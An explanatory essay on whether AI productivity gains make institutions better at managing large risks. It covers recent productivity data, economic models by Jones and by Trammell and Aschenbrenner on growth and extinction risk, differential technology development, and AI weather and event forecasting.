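# AI productivity gains, institutional efficiency and risk-taking

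## What the question is and how it can be measured

A productivity gain means more output from the same labour and capital, or the same output from less. Artificial intelligence (AI) now brings such gains in programming, office work, customer service and research. Economists mostly study these gains for their effect on growth and wages. The gains also matter for safety, because the institutions that guard against disasters depend on similar work, such as bank regulators reading filings and journal editors reading manuscripts. An institution here means a lasting organisation or set of rules. The most relevant are governments, regulators, firms, banks, journals and research funders.

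The question is whether institutions that get more done with the same effort will also manage large risks better and take fewer of them. A large risk is a possible loss too big for the institution that causes it to bear or repair. Examples include a banking crisis, where the bank at fault cannot compensate everyone it ruins, a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, and, at the extreme, human extinction. AI could help institutions foresee such dangers, but it also speeds up lending, building and experimenting, and the extra activity may add more danger than better checking removes.

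### Efficiency, skill and caution

Suppose a food inspectorate, the public body that inspects kitchens and processing plants, buys an AI tool that drafts its inspectors' reports. Each visit now takes less working time, so the inspectorate is more efficient, but nothing else about it has changed. The inspectors still check the same things, miss the same problems and apply the same rules.

If it had never bought the tool, a manager could have used past records to rank the plants by how likely they were to make people ill, and sent inspectors to the worst ones first. The hours and number of visits would stay the same, but fewer people would fall ill, so risk management would improve without saving any effort.

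Willingness to take risks can also change on its own. A minister may let shops sell a previously banned raw-milk cheese because the minister thinks the sales are worth some extra illness. This can happen without anyone working faster or misjudging the danger. Risk-taking here has its ordinary meaning of choosing an action with a more uncertain outcome, or a more serious worst case, in return for a higher expected gain.

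The three can also conflict. If the drafting tool fills in plausible findings and the inspectors stop reading them, visits take less time but their quality falls.

Efficiency, risk management and risk-taking need separate measures. Output per hour is an adequate measure of efficiency. Risk management can be judged by how many dangers an institution catches and how much harm follows from the ones it misses. This works tolerably for food poisoning but badly for rare catastrophes, because ten years without one could reflect either careful regulation or luck. Risk-taking can be judged by an institution's choices, such as how much a bank borrows and to whom it lends. For listed companies, researchers can also estimate systematic risk, the part of a firm's risk that moves with the whole market and that investors cannot remove by holding many different shares. This measure is narrow, since a chemical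 company could endanger a whole city without its shares tracking the market any more closely.

### Where the saved effort goes

Suppose a food inspectorate can handle 100 cases a month and AI raises that to 130. It could take on 130 cases, or it could stay at 100 and use the freed hours, about 23% of the total, to inspect each kitchen more thoroughly. It could also handle 100 cases with 23% fewer paid hours and return the savings to the treasury, or keep all its staff and leave the freed hours unused. Resources beyond what current work requires are called slack. An inspectorate needs slack when an outbreak forces it to visit twenty plants in a week, even though slack looks like waste in a normal month.

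Who becomes more productive also matters, because a more productive inspectorate does more checking, while a more productive food factory makes more food to check. An institution's capacity is the amount of hazardous activity it can check, prevent or respond to in a given time, and its load is the amount that reaches it in that time. AI can raise both, and there is no general reason to expect it to raise them equally.

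### The accounting

Total risk is the amount of hazardous activity multiplied by the hazard per unit of activity. If AI halves the hazard per unit but activity grows to 2.5 times its previous level, total risk rises by a quarter (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25). Measuring only the accident rate per unit would miss this increase. With the hazard per unit halved, total risk would fall only if activity less than doubled.

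Risk compensation, which means behaving less carefully because something has made the activity safer, can raise either factor in the multiplication, hazard per unit or the amount of activity. A plant that installs a contamination sensor may clean its machines less often, which reverses part of the fall in hazard per unit, or run them longer, which adds activity.

The same reasoning applies to checking. Suppose the inspectorate's capacity rises from 100 to 130 cases a month while its load rises from 100 to 200. Coverage, which is capacity divided by load, falls from 100% to 65%. The inspectors are 30% more productive, but 70 cases a month now go unchecked, up from zero. The resulting harm depends on how effective inspections are. If an unchecked case is five times as dangerous as a checked one, total risk rises from 100 units to 130 + 350 = 480. If inspections make no difference, it rises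 to 200. If the inspectors are good at picking out the 130 most dangerous cases, the harm is smaller than the coverage figure suggests. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and the debate is about the real ratios.

Measuring the risk of a catastrophe that can happen only once also requires a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e to the power of minus that sum. With a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the sum reaches 1 after a thousand years. The chance of surviving that long is about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero after that. If the rate starts at 0.1% a year but halves every fifty years, the sum never passes about 0.07, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 93%. A one-off improvement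 in safety therefore only delays catastrophe, while a lasting chance of survival requires a hazard rate that keeps falling fast enough. Economists' models of growth and catastrophe examine this condition.

Only some risks add up over time. State risk lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, while nuclear missiles are on alert, every year brings some chance of a mistaken launch, so the cumulative risk grows. Transition risk comes from developing or deploying something new. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. If they had been wrong, the danger would have come from that one test, and waiting another year would not have added to it.

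Faster progress shortens the time spent under a state risk, which reduces total risk if the next state is safer. It does not reduce a transition risk in this way, and it leaves less time for calculation before the transition. For example, a century at 0.1% a year followed by a transition that adds 0.05 gives a summed risk of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If haste halves the wait but doubles the transition risk, the sum is 0.05 + 0.10, which is also 0.15. Whether speed helps depends on which kind of risk is larger and how much haste increases the transition risk.

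### How large the gains are so far

The usual national measure is labour productivity, or output divided by hours worked. In US businesses outside farming, it rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Single quarters deserve little weight because the estimates can be revised substantially. This quarter's rate was first estimated at 3.6%, and the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put the yearly figure at 2.1%.

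Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown 2.3% a year, against 1.5% in the business cycle before that. This is weak evidence of an AI effect, because the faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT appeared and 2.3% is barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI's effect on the national figure has been small and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* names tighter immigration policy as one such cause. It removed many workers from less productive industries such as construction, which raises the average even if no one works better.

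Other economists see some evidence of a productivity gain from AI. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed position in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the American data, and now finds signs of AI in them. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, believes a small gain is beginning but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He says AI has so far shown up clearly only as demand, through spending on data centres and a rising stock market. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, was more reserved. He placed the benefits in the future and gave no date, Schneider (2026) reported in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*.

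The gains are also uneven. Productivity in the information sector, which includes software, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). American manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the latest year. This unevenness may matter more for risk than the average does, because a few fast-moving fields can create a lot of new work for regulators while the national figure barely changes.

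Surveys let researchers ask firms about AI directly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the executives' firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. American Action Forum's summary of the survey in *The Daily Dish* puts the average productivity gain so far at 0.29%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

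In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives, who reported larger productivity gains from AI, averaging 1.8% in 2025, and expected 3.0% in 2026. The researchers then compared these answers with the changes in revenue and employment that the same executives attributed to AI. Those changes implied smaller gains for 2025, of about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The gap may exist because revenue lags behind real improvement, as the researchers think, or more simply because people overrate tools they have just bought.

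Evidence from outside the United States is no clearer. Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) describes an official survey of nearly 10,000 businesses, in which 52% used AI and almost 60% of those said it had made workers more productive. That is roughly three in ten of the businesses surveyed, and the figures don't show how much productivity improved. Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* finds that AI adoption and labour productivity were positively correlated in Europe between 2021 and 2025. But higher productivity may lead to AI adoption rather than the reverse, since Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that were already more productive used AI more.

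Evidence of productivity gains is weakest in company accounts. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how deeply the largest listed American companies used AI, based on their annual filings. In 2025, only 11% had built it deeply into their business. Heavier users had higher profit margins, but their revenue per employee was not significantly different.

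This is consistent with experiments in which AI makes a particular job much faster. Baslandze and colleagues cite studies that found clear gains among customer-support agents and software developers. A task-level figure measures the improvement in one job. Estimating the gain for the whole economy requires multiplying that figure by the share of workers who use AI and the share of their work they use it for. The Economist quotes an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025. Suppose they used it on tasks that had filled a tenth of their week, and it cut the time for those tasks by a quarter. The saving across all workers would be 0.41 × 0.10 × 0.25, or about 1% of working time. Even that saving appears in the statistics only if people use the time to produce something that sells, which doesn't happen when a programmer finishes early and then waits two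 days for a colleague's review.

All these figures lag behind the technology. Both executive surveys describe firms around the end of 2025, and Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026. The headline US productivity measure covers only business, so it cannot show whether a government regulator has become more productive. The evidence on public offices comes mainly from trials of particular tools.

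The surveys offer a first hint about where the gains go. Nearly 90% of the New Zealand firms that used AI reported no change in staff numbers, so few had used the gains to cut staff. Among the American firms, Baslandze and colleagues found that gains were most closely associated with the aims of developing new products and reaching more customers, and less with cutting costs. The gains therefore seem to go more into extra output than extra checking, although neither survey was designed to measure safety.

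### Four positions and five questions

There are four main views on how AI productivity gains will affect risk. One is that richer societies take fewer risks, because people with more to lose will pay more to protect what they have. Another is that AI tools could let institutions find, check and contain dangers they now miss. Sceptics reply that institutions use efficiency gains to produce more, and take on more risk as they do. The fourth is that AI may make technology change faster than laws and regulators can adapt.

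Five questions of fact divide them. Do the gains reach governments and regulators, or mostly the firms they oversee? Do firms and banks take less risk after adopting AI? Does AI make scientific institutions better at finding and handling dangers, or does it mainly give them more papers to read? In computer security, do defenders keep up with attackers who use the same tools? And can an institution use its gains to improve safety when its rivals use theirs to move faster?

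## The case that richer societies take fewer risks

People buy the things they want most first, so each extra dollar goes on something they want less. An extra year of life doesn't lose its appeal in this way, and it is more enjoyable with more money to spend. As incomes rise, people should therefore be willing to give up more consumption to stay alive, and should want their governments to make the same trade. If this is right, a society that gets richer through AI should take fewer risks.

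### What people pay to stay alive

Each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the last, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. In a 2010 draft of *Life and Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the example of someone who already eats sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack, and would gain little from having it for breakfast too. An extra day of life is worth more to that person than an extra meal.

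The usual measure of what people would pay for survival is the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses about this figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. A year of life is then worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000.

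How that multiple changes with income depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. The case where γ equals 1 is called log utility because well-being then rises with the logarithm of consumption. When γ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise well-being past a certain ceiling.

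Jones writes the well-being from a year of consumption c as u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, is then

v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1).

If c is 1 at today's American average and v is 6 there, this becomes 7c − 1 when γ is 2 and 6 + ln c under log utility. If consumption doubles from $40,000 to $80,000, the value of a year of life rises from $240,000 to $1.04 million when γ is 2 and to about $535,000 under log utility. The value more than doubles in both cases, so people become willing to give up a larger share of their income for the same reduction in danger.

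This claim can be tested using the income elasticity of the value of life, which is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%. At today's incomes, Jones's formula implies an elasticity of about 1.2 under log utility and 2.2 if γ is 2. If data showed an elasticity below 1, a year of life would be worth a shrinking multiple of consumption as people got richer, and the first step of the argument would be wrong.

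### When a rich society stops gambling

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asks what this means for economic growth when some new technologies can kill. In the 2013 draft, Jones begins with a model he calls Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fixed percentage, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills. The gamble is worth taking as long as

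growth from research > π/(1−π) × v(c).

Suppose research offers 2% growth and carries a 0.1% chance of disaster. The gamble stops being worthwhile once a year of life is worth about 20 times a year's consumption. If γ is 2, that happens when people are about three times as rich as Americans are today. Under log utility (γ = 1), they keep gambling until they are around a million times as rich. The chance of disaster stays the same throughout, and a society that once accepted it stops only because life has become too valuable to risk. If γ is below 1, the value of a year of life relative to consumption levels off, and a society may keep gambling until disaster strikes.

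The Russian roulette model leaves out research that saves lives, so Jones adds ideas of this kind, such as vaccines or pollution scrubbers. Growth never stops completely in the extended model, but when γ is large enough the best policy moves scientists and workers towards safety. Consumption growth might fall from 4% a year to 1%. The people in this model care only about their own lives, so the shift doesn't depend on altruism towards later generations.

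### How much extinction risk AI could justify

Jones applied the same reasoning to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the 2023 working paper, he supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average over the past 150 years, and adds a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. He made up the 1% for illustration. A planner who wants the highest expected well-being uses the AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, a threshold found by dividing the growth rate by the yearly extinction risk.

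Under log utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold before life is that valuable. This takes 40 years of 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher, and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, the planner accepts a 2% chance. The hazard matters just as much as γ. If it is 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner never starts, because growth divided by hazard is 5, below today's multiple of 6.

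Jones also considers a single gamble, in which all the extinction risk comes at the moment a society adopts the AI. The table gives the largest risk the planner would accept.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

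When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because well-being is already close to its ceiling. The planner accepts much more risk for longer lives. In the last column, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the planner accepts more than a one-in-four chance of extinction in return. So although wealth makes people cautious about gambles for more consumption, it could make them bolder about gambles for medical progress. This exception is serious because AI companies promise medical progress as well as higher consumption.

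Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk than the table suggests. The acceptable risk also depends on whose wealth is counted. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so on Jones's reasoning they should be more willing to take the risk, and the same AI system could look too risky in a rich country but worthwhile in a poor one.

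### How risk could rise and then fall

Jones's planner can use the AI or refuse it, but cannot pay to make it safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) adds that option and follows the hazard rate over all future time. It builds on a preliminary paper of the same name (Aschenbrenner, 2019), which introduced the existential risk Kuznets curve. The name comes from economists' idea that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once the country is rich enough to clean up. Aschenbrenner suggested that the risk of human extinction might follow the same path, and that people now live near the top of the curve.

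In the 2024 model, technology A grows at a rate g and sets the most that society could consume. The planner picks the share x that people actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous production or by paying for things like pandemic detection. Consumption is therefore C = A·x. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. The danger here is a state risk.

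Trammell and Aschenbrenner set α at 1 and β at 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard, and halving the consumed share cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and people consume the same amount as before, the consumed share halves and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, or half its earlier level. Society can become safer without consuming less by spending the proceeds of growth on safety. This works only if β is larger than α.

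The planner maximises expected well-being, with γ at 1.5 and technology growing 2% a year. The discount rate ρ is also 2% a year, so well-being a century from now counts for about 14% as much as well-being today. Someone with little interest in the distant future could make the same choices as this planner.

At first the planner sacrifices no consumption, because people are poor enough to value it highly and the future they could lose is worth less than it will be later. While the consumed share stays at 100%, the hazard rises as fast as technology, by 2% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest starting in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They choose δ̄ so that the hazard today is about 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks at nearly 0.18% around 2049.

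From then on, the planner gives up consumption until a further 1% cut would cost as much well-being as it protects. In symbols,

C^(1−γ) = β·δ·v,

where v now stands for the value of civilisation's whole future. In the long run the consumed share falls 1.2% a year, so consumption grows 0.8% a year out of the 2% that technology makes possible. Better technology pushes the hazard up 2% a year, while the falling share pulls it down 2.4%. The hazard therefore falls only 0.4% a year and takes about 170 years to halve. The price is steep. After a century at the long-run rate, the share that people consume has fallen by 70%.

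The planner's condition, rewritten as δ = C^(1−γ)/(β·v), also shows why survival requires γ above 1. If γ is above 1, the value of the future levels off, because well-being has a ceiling, while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking as people get richer. The hazard then falls exponentially and cumulative risk stays finite. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow because the sum of 1/t over all future time is infinite.

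The argument therefore depends heavily on the value of γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, and they cite several studies that put γ above 1. Economists infer γ from choices, such as how much to work, that people have made at actual incomes. The survival result requires γ to stay above 1 at incomes many times higher than any yet observed.

### What faster growth adds

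With these numbers, the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.43. Only about 0.03 of that comes before the hazard peaks in 2049. The rest is spread over the following centuries, while the hazard is falling.

Faster progress lowers a state risk by shortening exposure to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and a world that repeated that century often enough would presumably be destroyed in one of them. If technology instead jumped ten years ahead overnight, the world would skip ten years of hazard, or about 0.011 of cumulative risk. This would multiply the chance of survival by e^0.011, raising it from about 65% by about 0.7 percentage points.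 Expected future growth also helps, because a more valuable future justifies stricter safety policy before the growth arrives.

The effect is small for such a large jump, and AI's measured gains are much smaller. If the whole world's technology advanced by the 1.8% that executives reported to Baslandze and colleagues for 2025, that would equal about eleven months of normal growth, and the chance of survival in the model would rise by about 0.06 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result applies only if dangerous and protective technologies speed up equally, and that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more than speeding up or slowing down everything.

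In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or if speed is itself dangerous. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they instead describe a growth rate that minimises cumulative risk, which is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and more safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, the safest rate can be finite once haste creates dangers of its own, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. The new version still counts against stopping growth altogether, but it gives less support to the idea that faster is always safer and leaves open whether AI could push growth past the safest rate.

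### The historical record

Natural disasters provide the clearest evidence that wealth protects people. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), Matthew Kahn found that richer countries have no fewer disasters than poorer ones but suffer fewer deaths from them. He also found fewer deaths in countries with better institutions. Rich countries tend to have better institutions, so it is hard to know how much of the protection is due to wealth itself. This evidence is also more about surviving hazards that nobody chose than about the risks governments and firms choose to take, such as building weapons, pathogens and AI systems.

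Long-run changes in health also fit the argument. American life expectancy rose from under 50 years to 77 during the twentieth century, while average incomes rose about sevenfold, as Jones recounts in a 2013 research summary. Jones cites William Nordhaus's argument that the two gains were about equally valuable. The two improvements together fit a society that wants longer life as well as more goods, although medical discoveries could have lengthened lives even if people's priorities had not changed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also says that models in which growing wealth shifts priorities towards safety "seem consistent with data".

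The record on very large risks is less comforting. In October 1962 the United States was richer than almost any society before it, and President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is consistent with this, because its hazard rises until about 2049. But they chose that date partly to make the illustration clear, and if the hazard hasn't started to fall, past records can't confirm that it will.

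An older version of the argument relies less on foresight. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer largely through resilience, or coping with harm as it appears, and less by trying to predict and prevent every danger. Wealth helps because money and skills can be used against many different threats. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, applies this to AI and argues that rich countries with adequate governance can solve problems as they arise. The argument is persuasive for floods and factory accidents, because survivors can learn from them and rebuild, but it is much weaker for extinction, which would leave no survivors.

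### Whether consumption or technology drives the danger

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that wealth would make extinction less likely, and criticises Aschenbrenner's earlier model, in which risk rises with total consumption and falls with spending on safety. According to a summary of Thorstad's argument, the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology rather than consumption. For example, a laboratory can create a dangerous virus even if people don't buy more goods. If so, there is no strong reason to expect a rich society to be safer because its people care less about buying more.

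Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism, and they are right about the objection as stated. In the newer hazard function, technology raises the danger directly, even if the planner's policy never changes. Risk can still fall because a richer planner gives up more consumption to offset that danger.

It remains unclear whether sacrificing consumption reduces risk enough. Banning a dangerous factory process reduces both risk and consumption, as in the model. But once instructions for making a pathogen are public, no sacrifice can withdraw them, and money can only buy defences such as detection and vaccines. For dangers like this, β may be low. In the model, if β is no larger than α, only a fall in consumption towards zero can prevent catastrophe, and the speed of growth doesn't affect the outcome.

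Nobody knows β for the most serious dangers. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard from AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a good reason to assume that β is greater than α, since the question of speed has no interesting answer otherwise, but the assumption could still be false.

### The assumption of good policy

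Risk falls in the simulation only because a planner starts making sacrifices at the right time and keeps increasing them, and the real world has no such planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this limit and say their result holds to the extent that governments balance consumption against safety, or eventually will. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current policy on extinction risk falls far short of this standard even if governments care little about the distant future.

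Jones's 2013 draft of *Life and Growth* makes a similar simplification. It works out the best allocation of resources and sets aside whether markets would reach it, though it notes that choices about safety may harm other people. This harm matters most when the possible loss is large. As a company's owners get richer, they may value their own lives more, but this gives them no reason to pay for everyone else's safety, and they would bear only a tiny part of the harm if their product caused a pandemic.

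Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster technological growth can reduce the chance of survival to zero if safety policy improves on a fixed schedule. Suppose the hazard equals technology multiplied by a policy factor that falls as 1/(1+t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

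Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, faster growth lowers risk partly because it brings severe regulation sooner. Some enthusiasts leave out this condition. 2PM, for example, tells executives that waiting doesn't eliminate risk and that they must outrun it.

They conclude that slowing technology reduces cumulative risk only if policy fails severely and for a long time. With their parameters, if the planner began making sacrifices 25 years late and then caught up at once, the chance of survival would fall by about one percentage point, slightly more than the ten-year leap in technology adds. If the sacrifices never began, the hazard would go on rising 2% a year, and the chance of surviving the next 150 years would be about 37%.

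## The case that AI tools make institutions better at handling danger

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model always knows how large the hazard is and can act on it at once. Real governments often learn of a danger late, misjudge it, disagree about what to do and respond slowly. Other writers argue that AI can help with each of these problems, whether or not it makes a society richer. Most of them expect this only if people build protective tools early and prepare institutions to use them.

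### Why the order of inventions matters

Sandbrink and colleagues proposed in *Differential technology development* (2022) that governments and research funders delay technologies that increase risk and bring forward those that reduce it. Some risk-reducing technologies are defensive, like a vaccine against an engineered virus. Others make a risky product safer or replace it, as solar panels replace coal plants. They cite low-emission energy as a precedent, because developing it early reduces the harm from climate change. In a later version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they accept that the approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and they judge that both are sometimes possible.

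Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls a similar idea defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for developing technology faster in general, but giving priority to tools that help people defend themselves over tools that help them do harm. He also wants these tools to be decentralised and democratic, so that safety doesn't depend on one powerful authority.

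Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply the idea to AI itself in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They regard AI progress as the greatest source of existential risk, but argue that some uses of AI could reduce that risk and that even a small head start for those uses could matter a lot. As an invented example, suppose a tool for designing pathogens spreads six months before a system that can catch outbreaks early, and each month in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total chance during the gap is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. If the detection system arrives three months sooner, the chance falls to about 6%, and if six months sooner, the gap disappears. Gaining a few months could therefore be worth a great deal of effort when technology is moving quickly.

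Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think companies will build most valuable tools soon after they become possible, so they don't think anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades. Tools that few customers would pay for could be brought forward further than most, perhaps by many months or even years. They suggest collecting training data for these tools, building tests of their performance and persuading AI companies to provide computing power for them. A small group can do this alone, while delaying a dangerous technology may require wide agreement. Speeding up a protective tool could also speed up AI in general, which might cancel the benefit. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) addresses this worry partly by pointing out that some tools, such as those for automated negotiation, are peripheral to core AI progress.

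### Noticing a threat

The best evidence that AI can improve warnings comes from weather forecasting, because forecasters can check each prediction within days. Traditional models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from historical records. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract.

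The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. In *ECMWF's AI forecasts become operational* (2025), it reported that the AI model outperformed the physics-based one by up to 20% on many measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. In July it added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time. The share that predict an event gives its rough probability, so if 17 put a storm over a city, the chance is about one in three.

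In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier found that the AI models' medium-range errors were typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based models. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra notice. The AI models also located tropical cyclones more accurately, but they generally did worse on the storms' strength, which they tended to underestimate. This is a serious fault in a warning system because a town may prepare for a weaker storm than the one that arrives. ECMWF has since developed a correction, described in its *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, though forecasts still miss the peak strength of some storms that intensify quickly.

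The US National Hurricane Center tests its forecasts in a similar way. It issues a forecast every six hours for each active storm, then measures the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its average error ranged from 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours to 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that Google DeepMind's AI model was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The official forecasters used AI models in live work for the first time that season, so the comparison doesn't show how AI performs against people working without it.

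The lead has since grown. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model's five-day predictions of storm tracks were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones, while its predictions of storm strength were about as accurate. In a test on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). Google DeepMind compares this gain to a decade of ordinary progress. That progress was already considerable, since Cangialosi and colleagues record that track errors at one to three days fell by about 75% over the past couple of decades.

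Disease outbreaks are a harder test. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI-assisted monitoring could detect a dangerous virus early enough to contain it. The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series on AI and political power, proposes monitoring wastewater for any pathogen that is quickly becoming more common. Neither proposal has results comparable to those from weather forecasting. Google DeepMind trained its model on records of nearly 5,000 storms, but there are far fewer pandemics to learn from. A monitoring system could still learn from ordinary flu seasons and local outbreaks, though its performance on those may not predict how well it would detect a virus that someone has designed to evade it.

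### Judging how likely it is

An institution that notices a possible danger has to decide how seriously to take it. AI systems can now estimate the probability of political and economic events about as well as skilled people. One of them, Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyses the reasoning and produces the final number, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

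The forecasting platform Metaculus compares such systems with ten professional forecasters. In the summer 2026 round, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A gap at least this large would be very common even between equally good teams (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot in 2026, and a team of all 274 bots did about 12 points worse than the professionals, so an agency would need to choose its bots carefully.

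The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 using ForecastBench, its own test comparing AI with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. It adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

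People and bots competed in the same season in the Metaculus result, so the complaint about old human forecasts, though fair, doesn't apply to it. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but he now thinks they are close. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he also discloses work with an AI forecasting company.

These tests are poor at measuring how well anyone forecasts rare catastrophes. ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 60% chance to an event whose true chance is 50% loses (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 points on average, compared with someone who gives the true chance. Someone who gives 1% to a catastrophe whose true chance is 0.1% loses only about 0.00008,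 despite overstating the danger tenfold. A contest would need an enormous number of questions about rare events to detect that mistake. AI's success in contests is therefore good evidence that it could help a foreign ministry judge whether a ceasefire will last until spring, but much weaker evidence that it could estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic this century.

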